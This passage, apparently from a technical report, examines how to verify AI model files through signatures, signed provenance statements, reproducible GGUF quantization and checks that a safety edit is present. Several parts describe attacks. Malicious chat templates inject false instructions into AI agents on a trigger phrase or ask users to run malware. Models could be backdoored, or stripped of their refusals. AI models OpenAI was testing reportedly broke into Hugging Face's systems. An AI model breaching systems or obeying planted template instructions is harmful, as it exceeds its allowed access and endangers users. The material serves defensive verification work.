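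By November 2026, attackers were using templates in real attacks. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report for the security project Malspark, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total. Some people may have downloaded more than once, so the number of victims could be lower than the title suggests. Three of the models had templates that inserted a false instruction for AI agents when a user's message contained a trigger phrase. The other two, from an account called Mir2k, used two parts of the file at once.

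Software that loads a GGUF file uses a header and a table at the start to find the weights, and ignores anything after the last weight. Mir2k used this unread space to hide a Windows program that gives an attacker control of a computer. Later, on 26 November, the account rewrote the templates so that the models would output a request for users to run a command that activates the program. Safetensors, another common format for weights, does not allow data to be hidden this way, because its software rejects a file that contains anything beyond the declared weights.

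Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean GGUF file without changing the weights, so an inspector who compared only the weights would have found nothing wrong with either model. An OMS signature covers the hidden parts too, because it covers every byte of a GGUF file. If an honest publisher had signed the file and Mir2k had then tampered with it, the signature check would have failed. But Mir2k was the publisher, so it could have signed the first version, changed the template and signed again, and both signatures would have been valid. Only a user who had kept the earlier hash would have known that the file had changed.

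The scan provides little evidence about how many templates weaken a model's refusals. Düzgün was looking for attacks on users' computers, and an instruction to be less cautious might look like any other customisation.

Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Cornelißen could identify the file without downloading or running it because the hash Ollama listed matched the one in Düzgün's report. A shared list of bad hashes could work as a crude form of revocation, though changing a single byte of the file would evade it.

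A signature on the base weights also doesn't cover any safety edit that A distributes as a separate file, such as an adapter or a policy patch. A could sign the adapter separately, but C could then leave it out and still present two valid signatures. Red Hat objects to signing files one by one because users can mix and match them. If A instead signs one manifest covering both the base weights and the adapter, the check fails when the adapter is missing from the folder, but a passing check still doesn't show that C's software loaded the adapter.

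The person checking can also weaken the check by excluding files. By default, the signing tool ignores files related to Git, a system for tracking changes, and the user can exclude others. IBM's instructions exclude two Git paths, which is harmless, but excluding the chat template would weaken the check. An inspector should therefore ask which files the check left out as well as whether it succeeded.

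### Two incidents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the models gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. That may well be right, but outsiders mostly had to rely on the company's statement.

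If publishers had signed their models before July, with keys or logins that Hugging Face did not control, anyone could then have downloaded a model, hashed the files and compared them with the publisher's manifest. If enough people had done this for the most popular models, matching results would have been independent evidence that the intruder had not changed them. Even a dated list of hashes, stored somewhere other than Hugging Face, would have allowed much the same comparison.

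An intruder might still have got past such a check by rolling back the model, which means replacing W1 with W0 and putting A's old signature beside it, or by deleting the signature. A missing signature would hardly attract attention on a hub where few models have one, so the KServe proposal would have KServe block a model whose required signature is absent.

Automatic signing by the hub, as on Kaggle, would have given weaker evidence in this case. If the hub vouches for the uploader's identity, an intruder with enough control over the hub might be able to get altered files signed in A's name. The log would then contain a signing event that A did not recognise, and A could raise the alarm if it was monitoring the log.

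The other incident was an impersonation. On 24 November 2026 a new account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", a name taken from Meta's Llama family. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security company JFrog, reports that an AI agent had built it and that instead of weights it contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled this and twelve related repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

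A user who required Meta's signature would have rejected the file. But the word "tuned" suggests that someone else modified the model, and Meta would not have signed even a genuine third-party version. The user would have had to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar account, and a valid signature from that account would only have confirmed that the file came from it.

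## Recording the edit in a signed provenance statement

A's signature on W1 shows who published it but not how it differs from W0. A can record the difference in a signed provenance statement.

### How a statement refers to a file

The usual container is the in-toto statement, which OMS already uses for its list of hashes. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* requires a format version, a subject and a predicate type, and makes the predicate optional. The subject lists the files the claim is about and their hashes. The predicate is the claim itself, and software uses the predicate type to interpret it.

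Software matches a statement to a file only by hash, so C can't make W0 pass for W1 by renaming it. If the subject lists several hashes for one file, a single match is enough. A buyer should therefore ignore hashes from outdated algorithms such as SHA-1, since attackers can construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

The Python package index displays a provenance statement for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a tool for tracing a model's ancestry. The statement links the hash of the downloadable file to a specific revision of the source code and to the automated job that published it on GitHub's machines. A fine-tuned model needs a similar statement, with base weights and training data in place of source code.

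SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of rules for such records. Its format requires the type of build, the parameters the user chose and the identity of the service that ran the build. SLSA's *Build* grades records by how hard they are to forge:

| Level | Requirement | Who could still forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There may be no record to forge |
| 1 | A record exists, possibly unsigned | Almost anyone who handles it |
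| 2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the record | Someone who attacks the service, which may be easy |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from the user's build steps | The service's operator, or an attacker with an exceptional exploit |

At SLSA level 1, an engineer at A could type the record for W1 by hand. At level 3, an engineer would have to break into the training platform to pass off W0 as W1. But A probably owns that platform, and under SLSA, a buyer has to trust the people who run the build service. Level 3 therefore protects the hospital much better against a rogue employee at A than against A itself.

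SLSA also allows a level 3 record for W1 to name the base model without giving its hash. The record must include all the user's parameters, but the hashes of the files they refer to belong in a separate list of dependencies. That list is optional, and SLSA requires only a best effort to complete it.

### Formats that could hold a safety edit

CycloneDX is a format for bills of materials, which list the components of a piece of software. Ecma International published version 1.7 as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), which also covers machine learning models.

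CycloneDX's fields for a component's history suit a safety edit fairly well. Its *Pedigree* describes an ancestor field, where A could enter W0, and a patch field, which holds a change, or a link to it, and the problem it fixes. A could link to its adapter and describe the problem as the model answering requests for methods of self-harm. However, all the examples patch ordinary code rather than weights.

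For models, CycloneDX also has a field for performance metrics, which could hold a refusal rate. Its example, for a text-to-speech model, identifies the base model by name and version, without a hash. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* lists keywords for the tuning method, including full fine-tuning, several kinds of adapter and a trained prefix like the policy patch. It has none for unlearning or abliteration, although publishers may add their own. The page calls the property "tune_method" in its definition and "tuning_method" in its example, so software that looks for only one spelling would miss the other.

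The larger problem is that hardly any of this is mandatory. At the top level, the official CycloneDX 1.6 schema requires only the name of the format and its version number. Even the list of components is optional, so a bill of materials that omits the safety edit is still valid. Governments have begun to ask for more from software bills of materials in general. For example, the minimum elements published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) add the author's signature.

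SPDX, a rival format, has an AI profile with optional fields for training information, test metrics and a safety risk rating. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) points out that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker can change the hashes in them. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* proposes signing the files with C2PA's own format.

That format handles the link to W0 better than the others. It treats the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients" of a fine-tuned model or an adapter, and an ingredient can carry a hash. An adapter running with its base model can be recorded as one fine-tuned model or as an ensemble of two, but C2PA has not yet explained how to record an ensemble. It also leaves details such as training settings and model cards to future guidance.

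*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), focuses more on who makes each claim than on fields. It distinguishes claims that a file has a certain hash, claims that a particular process made it from particular inputs, and claims that it has some property, such as a test score. Each claim ends by identifying who vouches for it. An OMS signature alone covers only the first kind, and CoSAI notes that the signing project hopes to support signed provenance in later releases.

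*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records for training data, weights, quantization, deployment and each answer a model gives. It is one person's draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, and its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026. The introduction mentions fine-tuning, but the chain has no record for it, so W0 and W1 could each have a valid record with nothing connecting the two.

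Sharif's quantization record is more useful to B. It contains the hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the tool, and the largest rounding error in each layer. Buyers can reject files whose errors are too large. This check might catch crude tampering, but it would not catch B quantizing W0 instead of W1 by mistake. In the earlier example with steps 0.01 wide, rounding moves a weight by up to 0.005, and the safety edit moved each weight by only 0.0002. If B quantized W0, the largest difference from W1 would be at most 0.0052, compared with up to 0.005 if B had correctly quantized W1.

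The formats compare as follows on the parts of A's edit that matter most:

| Format | Hash of W0 | How A made the edit | Safety test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA | Optional | Build type and parameters, both mandatory | No field |
| CycloneDX | Optional | Optional method keyword and patch | Optional performance metrics |
| C2PA | In the base-model ingredient | Fine-tuning dataset as an ingredient | Possibly through a linked model card |
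| Sharif's draft | No field | No field | No field |

### A worked statement for W1

A could combine the useful parts in an in-toto statement with a new predicate type. With made-up values and the punctuation left out, it might look like this:

```
SUBJECT
  model             model-a 1.1       sha256 c41d...   (W1)

PREDICATE TYPE      safety-edit, version 1

PREDICATE
  base model        model-a 1.0       sha256 7e02...   (W0)
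  edit              rank-8 adapter    sha256 59ba...
  method            supervised fine-tuning, then merged
  purpose           refuse requests for methods of self-harm
  training data     12,000 examples   commitment e6f3...
  safety test       1,000 requests    sha256 0d97...
  file tested                         sha256 c41d...   (W1)
  result            refused 968 (base model: 412)
  replaces          model-a 1.0
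  issued            14 April 2026
  expires           14 July 2026
```

A model usually consists of many files, so each model hash here covers a whole release. CoSAI describes how to compute this hash by hashing the list of the files' hashes. The hash of the edit is the hash of the adapter file. If A had fine-tuned all the weights, the edit would be a file of differences about as large as the model.

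A probably won't publish the training data, since it consists largely of requests for dangerous information. Instead, A adds a long random number to the data and publishes a hash of the result as its commitment. If a regulator later asks for the data, A hands over the data and the number, and the regulator recomputes the hash to check that it matches. Without the random number, anyone who suspected that A had used a particular dataset could confirm it by hashing that dataset.

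Sharif's draft commits to training data with a Merkle tree. A would hash each example, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained. To show later that a particular example was among the 12,000, A would need to reveal only that example and up to 14 other hashes.

The statement needs a new predicate type because it includes an expiry date. SLSA lets publishers add their own fields to its format, but software must ignore any it doesn't recognise. SLSA therefore advises that ignoring an added field should never turn a refusal into an acceptance. An expiry date would break this rule, because software that ignored it would accept an expired statement. A new predicate type could make the date mandatory. The in-toto project maintains a collection of vetted types and invites proposals when none of them fits.

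If the statement has an expiry date, A can withdraw support for W1 by not renewing the statement. This partly solves the rollback problem, as long as buyers' systems check the date.

### Accepting or refusing a file

Suppose the hospital decides to run Q on its own machines. B has signed a statement with Q as its subject and W1 as its source. The hospital's system could then check Q as follows:

1. Hash Q and find a statement with that hash in its subject.
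2. Check that B signed the statement, and that the hospital accepts this signer for the build service that B used.
3. Take the source hash from B's statement, find A's statement about that file, and check A's signature and the expiry date.
4. Check that the base model is W0 and that the purpose of the edit is the one the hospital needs.
5. Check that the refusal rate is high enough and that the hash of the tested file is Q's.

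Q would fail at step 5 because A tested W1. Since quantization can undo a safety edit, the hospital should not accept A's result as evidence about Q. The hospital needs another test statement with Q's hash. Either B or an independent laboratory could supply it, because CoSAI's scheme lets anyone add signed claims about an existing model.

If B had quantized W0 by mistake and its build service had recorded this correctly, the hospital's system would stop at step 3 because A never issued a safety-edit statement for W0.

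*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026) proposes a general system of this kind. A gate checks every model, adapter or dataset before an organisation uses it for training or deployment, and allows, quarantines or blocks it. For training, the gate checks for signed claims about the data, code, software environment, settings and hardware. For release, it checks for signed claims about the file's identity and format, any code the file contains, scan results and a summary of tests. The gate also runs its own scans and records each decision.

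In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. An organisation with a suitable tool can then load the model in an isolated environment, and the gate blocks the model if it tries to contact the internet.

The four-page position paper has no experimental results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate against a compromised software package, malicious models from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. They would measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules, as well as delays and false alarms on clean files.

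The false alarms may matter most. Few models carry even a signature, so a strict gate would quarantine nearly everything, and staff would soon get used to granting exceptions. The gate also wouldn't distinguish W0 from W1 without an added rule, because the test summary that Tan and colleagues ask for only includes minimal checks that the model works, which W0 would pass.

### False and incomplete statements

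All of these checks depend on the signers telling the truth. If B quantized W0 and knowingly wrote W1's hash in the source field, its signature would be valid and the hospital's system would accept the statement. CoSAI acknowledges that buyers decide whom to trust, believe what those signers claim, and trust a signer less in future if a claim turns out to be false. This remedy comes too late for the hospital's patients, and it depends on somebody discovering the lie.

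Omissions are harder to discover. For example, A could plant an undeclared backdoor by adding a few hundred examples to the training run for the refusals. The adapter would then contain both changes, and every hash in the statement would be correct. A checker with W0 and the adapter could confirm that together they produce W1 without learning about the backdoor.

The other entries have similar weaknesses. The commitment prevents A from changing the dataset later, but it does not prove that A trained on that dataset. A could also run ten safety tests and report only the best result. In Sharif's draft, C signs every answer together with the hash of the model that produced it, but C could use a file that costs less to run and attach Q's hash. The draft includes a field for hardware attestation, which would make that substitution harder.

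Having more parties sign more statements helps against some kinds of dishonesty. CoSAI recommends signing one statement when training ends and another at publication, because someone inside the company could tamper with the model in between. The two hashes would then differ, and the insider would need control of both signing processes to hide the change. *Atlas* (2025), a prototype for recording a model's history, supports signed records at any stage of development.

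A signed statement also has legal and practical value when it is false, because it identifies who made the claim. It is also easier to disprove than a vague announcement that a model is "safer", since an investigator can check whether a particular file came from W0, with the stated dataset and test score.

### Estimating ancestry from the weights

Most models have no signed provenance statement, so an inspector may have to infer where a model came from. Cisco has released a free tool for this, which compares two models with each other or one model with a database of about 150 base models (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 30 April 2026).

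It starts with the configuration files, which describe the number and arrangement of the weights. If these are inconclusive, it compares the weights in five ways. One is to compare the pattern of similarities between the lists of numbers that represent different words. This pattern differs between independently trained models and survives fine-tuning.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. It misclassified 4 of the 111, an accuracy of 96.4%, and identified every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized derivative. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. However, according to the tool's documentation, Cisco weighted the five comparisons using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one, so accuracy on new models could be lower.

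The tool does not reveal a small edit. W0 and W1 have the same architecture, so it reports a "Confirmed Match" based on the configuration files alone. Comparing the weights wouldn't help much either. The edit in the earlier example moved each weight by a hundredth of the weights' standard deviation, so the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical weights, would be about 0.99995, well above the tool's 0.75 cutoff for a high-confidence match. A version of W1 with its refusals removed would score almost the same.

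Ancestry tests are more useful for catching larger lies. If C claimed to run a version of A's model but its file came from a different family, the inspector would have good reason to ask questions. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) recommend using ancestry results to prompt further investigation rather than as proof. They applied Cisco's comparison of weights to 22 Nemotron models that NVIDIA had built on Alibaba's Qwen. On average, Qwen models made up 20.9% of each one's 15 closest relatives, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalogue. For six Nemotron models built on Meta's Llama, the figure was zero. The groups clearly differ, but Chang and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't prove a particular line of descent.

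*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, which Shang, Li and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describes a more specific test that uses both the claimed parent and the claimed descendant. The test treats the difference between their weights as a third model and uses sample inputs to measure the knowledge in each of the three. Shang and colleagues then check whether the parent's knowledge and the change add up to the descendant's, and accept the relationship if the score passes a threshold. They report reliable results on image classifiers, image generators and language models, including when someone tries to disguise the relationship.

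Even a perfect ancestry test would not show the hospital whether its model still has the refusals. W1 and a copy of W1 with the refusals removed both descend from W0, so both should pass.

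## Rebuilding a quantized model from its signed source

An ancestry test might show that Q belongs to the same family as A's model, but the hospital needs to know that B made Q by quantizing W1 and changed nothing else. B can claim this in a provenance statement, but might be lying or mistaken. To check the claim without trusting B, someone has to quantize W1 again and compare the result with Q bit by bit.

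### Debian's record

Reproducible builds have let software developers check compiled programs by rebuilding them from source for more than a decade. Levsen (2026) reports in *reproduce.debian.net* that 93.2% of packages in Debian's 2017 release were reproducible, and 96.9% in its 2023 release. Most failures have mundane causes, such as a build that writes the date or a folder name into the finished file. Contributors have fixed 4,347 bugs of this kind.

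Those percentages come from a stress test that varies the build conditions. Since late 2024, Debian has also run a check that is closer to what a user needs. A server takes a package that Debian distributes, rebuilds it in the environment Debian recorded for the original build, and checks whether the result matches the distributed package exactly. In May 2026, 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in the next release matched.

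That month Debian also announced, in *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026), that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian now keeps a new package out of the next release if the server can't reproduce it, and holds back any update that makes a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

Levsen urges other people to run rebuild servers so that users don't have to rely on one person alone. Five or six such servers exist for Debian. Debian (2026) also packages repro-threshold, a tool that lets a user's computer require a minimum number of rebuilders to confirm a package before installing it.

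Other projects are further behind. IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, has reproducible builds for two out of three apps, according to Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work. A distributor can also break a match that a developer had achieved, as Google's Play Store did with the messaging app Signal (Reproducible Builds, 2025). B is in a similar position, since it gives users a file that differs from the one the developer signed.

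### What goes into a quantized file

Most GGUF files come from llama.cpp, a free program for running and quantizing models. Liu and Tsai describe its output as the result of a transformation T with five inputs:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

| Input | What it is |
|---|---|
| W | The full-precision weights that B feeds to the quantizer |
| θ, the recipe | The number format for each tensor, which is one of the few hundred arrays that hold the model's weights |
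| C, the calibration data | Statistics on which weights matter most, which B collects by running the model on sample text |
| M | The tokenizer, chat template and descriptive data |
| E, the environment | The version of llama.cpp, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor |

B's signature on Q would be valid whatever inputs B used. Only someone who has all five inputs, or can guess the missing ones, can rerun T to check whether Q is what B says it is.

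### None of 198

To find out how often an outsider could do this, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, usually a popular 4-bit version, and checked for obtainable full-precision weights, obtainable calibration data, the quantizer version and a record of the build environment.

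None of the 198 had all four. No file could have contained all four by itself, because GGUF has no field for the llama.cpp version or the build environment, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, eighteen of them because two publishers include it in a standard template. No card listed the compiler, the processor type or the compiler setting that mattered most. Sixty mentioned hardware such as Apple's chips, but only as something to run the model on.

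The sources were much easier to get. Liu and Tsai could obtain the full-precision weights and any calibration data for 148 repositories, or about 75%, which lacked only the record of the version and environment. The other 50 also lacked one of the sources.

The figure of 148 is generous for the purpose of checking safety edits, because Liu and Tsai counted a repository if it named a base model with public weights, even if the quantized file came from a fine-tuned version of that model. If B's card named W0 as the base model, Q would count as having an obtainable source, but nobody could confirm the safety edit by quantizing W0. Only 111 repositories contained a full-precision GGUF file of their own.

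The zero means that nobody recorded enough about the environment, but a rebuilder can still guess it. If a rebuilder tries ten plausible environments and one produces Q exactly, the match is as convincing as if B had recorded the environment, because two different files almost never have the same hash. If none of them produces Q, the rebuilder may have guessed wrong or B may have tampered with the file.

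### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai tried this with four of the repositories, all from the publisher bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each contained full-precision weights, calibration data, a 4-bit file and an 8-bit file, and each model card named the llama.cpp release. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the number in each name is roughly how many billion weights the model has.

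With only the information on the card, they reproduced one file of the eight. They then added the exact recipe and, on arm64, the processor type in recent Apple computers, switched off one compiler setting. On x86, the type in most PCs and servers, that setting had no effect for the recent releases. The tensors in seven files now matched on x86, and those in five matched on arm64:

| File | Card alone | Recipe and setting, x86 | Recipe and setting, arm64 |
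|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | No | No | No |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | No | Yes | All but one tensor |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | No | Yes | All but one tensor |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The recipe was missing from the cards because a label like "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully describe it. The label stands for a standard mixture of formats, mostly 4-bit, and bartowski had changed the mixture. In the Qwen3.5 models, some tensors kept 32 bits per weight and others got 5, 6 or 8, so between 75 and 100 tensors differed from the standard. Anyone can read the true recipe from the finished file, which lists the format of every tensor. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild all 23 versions that bartowski had published.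 No version matched when they used the label, but all 23 did when they used the recipe. For a 4-bit version of one of IBM's Granite models, 263 of the 363 tensors matched at first, and all 363 matched once they used the recipe.

The two small mismatches on arm64 are harmless. In one tensor, some blocks contain only zeros, and the two processor types store these zeros as different codes. The files therefore fail a strict comparison, even though the restored weights are identical.

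The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B is the real failure. Its publisher used an older llama.cpp release, which tailored its quantization code to the processor of whoever compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting, but the best matched only 170 of 339 tensors, and they never found the publisher's environment. *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025) changed llama.cpp to omit this tailoring when someone wants a reproducible build. The change doesn't help with files that people had already made and shared.

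Liu and Tsai also tried to recompute the calibration data for the smallest model by running the same release of llama.cpp on the sample text linked from the card. The structure came out the same, including the number of text units behind each of 186 entries, but the importance values in every entry differed slightly, typically by about 0.005%. The values from their x86 and arm64 machines also differed from each other, by about 0.002%. Rounding may explain the differences, because each value is a sum over a long text, and processors that add numbers in different orders round differently. Switching off the compiler setting made no difference here, and the publisher had presumably used hardware that Liu and Tsai didn't try.

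These differences were tiny, but quantizing with the recomputed data changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself, because an outsider can't reliably recreate it from the text.

Before quantizing W1 to produce Q, B converts it from the format A published it in to a full-precision GGUF file. Liu and Tsai repeated this conversion for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and got exactly the file that bartowski had published. This is a single success, but it suggests that a rebuilder could follow the whole path from the developer's signed weights to the quantized file.

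### One rounding or two

The compiler setting that mattered controls how a processor computes a × b + c. The processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both operations at once and round only at the end. The second way is called contraction, and compilers use it because it is fast.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.11 × 1.13 + 0.111. The exact product is 1.2543. If the computer rounds the product to 1.25 before adding 0.111, it gets 1.361, which it rounds to 1.36. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.3653, which it rounds to 1.37. Both are legitimate ways to do the calculation.

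A quantizer does many of these sums when it chooses the scale for a block of weights. It tries several scales, adds up the rounding errors each would cause and picks the best one. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can change which one it picks, and a different scale changes the codes in the block. In a test with an identical source file, default copies of llama.cpp on the two processor types produced different files for three of the four formats tested. The exception was an 8-bit format that doesn't search for a scale. On each machine, ten repeated runs gave the same file.

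This is a harder problem than Debian's timestamps, which developers can simply strip out. Here the differences are in the weights themselves.

Still, the remedy is easy. When Liu and Tsai switched contraction off, all four formats matched across the two processor types. To see whether this made the model worse, they measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In the one small model and one format they tested, it rose from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

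llama.cpp does not switch contraction off by default. A proposal to do so dates from July 2026, and it was still open in September. The project has released several versions since then, starting with the one that ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026) announced on 13 November. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.0リリース* (2026) highlights audio models and automatic quantization to a chosen file size among the changes in the next version. The quantization code itself belongs to a library called ggml, and for its release of 4 December, Local Model Watch's *ggml v1.2.0リリース* (2026) highlights support for new number formats. Neither summary mentions reproducible quantization, so the proposal has probably not gone through, though a summary could easily leave out one compiler setting.

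### When honest rebuilds differ

Suppose the hospital pays a laboratory to rebuild Q, and the laboratory's file is slightly different. If B didn't record its environment, the difference could come from rounding or from B altering the file. The laboratory could try more environments, but it might not find the right one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liu and Tsai made four honest rebuilds and got three different files, none of which matched the published one.

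The laboratory can also check how large the differences are. In a 4-bit version of the same model, a change of environment affected about 0.22% of the weights and typically moved each by 1.4% of the weights' standard deviation. Tampering with a stored code moves the weight by at least one full step, typically about 27% of a standard deviation. Liu and Tsai therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 10% of a standard deviation. Honest rebuilds had few such weights, and randomly placed tampering added more.

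If the laboratory knows which two environments it is comparing, it can detect random one-step changes to 0.02% of the weights. If it has to allow for any of the five pairs of environments that Liu and Tsai measured, the detection threshold rises to 0.2%, so about two million altered weights could go undetected in this small model. A targeted change can stay below these thresholds and still alter the model's output.

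The comparison is better at catching the mistake the hospital has most reason to expect, that B quantized W0. In the earlier example, where the safety edit moved every weight by 0.0002, about 2% of the 4-bit codes differed between the edited and unedited versions. This is ten times the higher threshold, so the laboratory would notice. But 0.0002 was roughly the largest movement in the runs behind that example. If the typical weight moved a tenth as far, only about 0.2% of the codes would differ, and the laboratory might mistake the difference for rounding noise. Because W0 and W1 are both public, the laboratory would do better to quantize both and check which result is closer to Q.

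### What B should sign

Liu and Tsai recommend that the quantizer sign a manifest of everything it used, in addition to the finished file. For Q it might look like this, with made-up values:

```
OUTPUT
  model-a-1.1-Q4_K_M.gguf             sha256 93fe...   (Q)

SOURCE
  model-a 1.1, as published by A      sha256 c41d...   (W1)
  converted to full-precision GGUF    sha256 a8b0...

RECIPE
  format of each of 339 tensors       sha256 20c7...

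CALIBRATION
  importance file                     sha256 f15e...

OTHER FILES
  tokenizer                           sha256 7d3a...
  chat template                       sha256 b962...

ENVIRONMENT
  llama.cpp b10448, gcc, x86-64, contraction off
```

With this manifest, B's claim is specific enough for a stranger to test, but the hashes of the importance file and the converted weights are useful only if B also publishes those files. SLSA's format already has places for most of these entries, and Liu and Tsai suggest a version that makes them mandatory for quantized models. Sharif's draft standard covers the build environment only through a hash of the quantization tool, and someone with a different kind of computer couldn't use that hash to build an equivalent tool.

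B has to give the exact release because the quantizer keeps changing. *ggml-quants : weighted rounding algorithms with cumulative search* (compilade) proposes a new method of choosing scales and codes, which would produce different files from the same weights. The llama.cpp documentation recommends a website that quantizes models without requiring an installation, and that site updates to the newest code every six hours. A promise of compatibility between versions wouldn't necessarily help. *Llama.cpp promises stable API with major version rules* (Daws, 2026) describes a commitment to signal any change that could break software using llama.cpp's libraries. A change in rounding wouldn't break such software, so it could arrive without a new major version.

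The manifest needs separate entries for the tokenizer and the chat template because a comparison of weights doesn't cover them. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors in their trial because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's location on the publisher's disk into the start of the GGUF file, where two honestly built files can therefore differ. The chat template is also in that part of the file. A rebuilder who skipped the whole part would accept a model with matching weights and a malicious template, like those Düzgün found. It would be safer to remove the disk location from both files and compare everything else.

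Under Liu and Tsai's proposal, the hospital could leave this work to independent rebuilders. Each would recompute Q from the manifest, sign a statement that it did or didn't match, and enter the statement in a transparency log, where B couldn't remove a bad result unnoticed. The hospital would look up the results by Q's hash. If honest rebuilds always agree, a single honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false manifest.

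Rebuilding a quantized model would take little computation compared with training. llama.cpp quantizes on ordinary processors, and Liu and Tsai did all their rebuilding on one Apple computer and one workstation. Some of the software already exists. The free tool ggufpacker bundles the inputs of a quantization and publishes signed results showing that different machines produced the same file. According to its developers, most 4-bit files made without the contraction fix don't match exactly, so the tool can't verify them.

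Liu and Tsai didn't test GPTQ or AWQ, two methods that quantize models on graphics processors. They think exact rebuilding may not be possible with these methods, in which case a buyer would have to rely on hardware attestation.

### Opening only some of the blocks

A rebuilder could save effort by checking a random sample of Q. The quantizer works on blocks of 256 weights, and B could commit to all the blocks with a Merkle tree, the structure of paired hashes that Sharif's draft uses for training examples. The rebuilder would then pick blocks at random, ask B to open them, and recompute only those.

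If Q has N blocks, someone has altered m of them and the rebuilder opens k, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered block. With 10 blocks, 2 of them altered and 3 opened, there are 120 possible samples, and 56 of them miss both altered blocks. The chance of detection is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

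For a large model, P is very close to 1 − (1 − k/N)^m, so the share of blocks that the rebuilder must open depends almost entirely on how many are altered:

| Altered blocks | Share to open for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 1 | 95% |

Checking even 3% of the blocks is a lot of work. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks, so the rebuilder would open some 800,000 of them, and the hashes needed to prove that they belong to Q could take up more than half a gigabyte. The rebuilder also needs the matching source weights. If A signed a single hash of the whole source file, the rebuilder has to download all 14 gigabytes to check it, and might as well quantize the whole model.

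Sampling is much better at catching B's honest mistake, because an edit to every weight changes codes throughout the model. If 2% of the codes differ between the versions made from W0 and W1, 99.4% of blocks contain at least one difference, so checking one block would almost certainly reveal that B had used the wrong file. If only 0.2% differ, about 40% of blocks are affected, and checking six random blocks gives a 95% chance of finding a difference. This assumes that a correct rebuild would match exactly. Otherwise, a difference in one block could be rounding noise.

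### What an exact match leaves open

Levsen points out that rebuilding insecure software reproducibly doesn't make it secure, and the same is true of models. If every rebuilder reproduces Q, the hospital can be confident that Q came from the source and settings in B's manifest, but not that the source was safe. A malicious publisher could even prepare weights that misbehave only after quantization.

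B also chooses two of the inputs, the recipe and the calibration data. Either choice could affect how much of the safety edit survives rounding, and anyone who rebuilds the model with the same choices will get B's result. The manifest at least records both choices, so an expert could ask why B stored a particular tensor with so few bits.

The rebuild also takes W1 as its starting point, so it can't show that W1 contains the edit A announced.

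## Checking the edit itself by retraining, weight comparison and proofs

To check W1 itself, someone has to confirm that it is W0 plus the edit A announced. The method depends on what A gives them. The check is easy if A publishes the adapter, and hard if A keeps both the weights and the training data secret.

### Merging the adapter again

Suppose W0, W1 and the adapter are all public, and A's provenance statement lists their hashes. A verifier can check the edit without the training data by multiplying the adapter's two thin matrices, adding the product to W0 and comparing the result with W1. For a rank-8 adapter and a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this takes about 134 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

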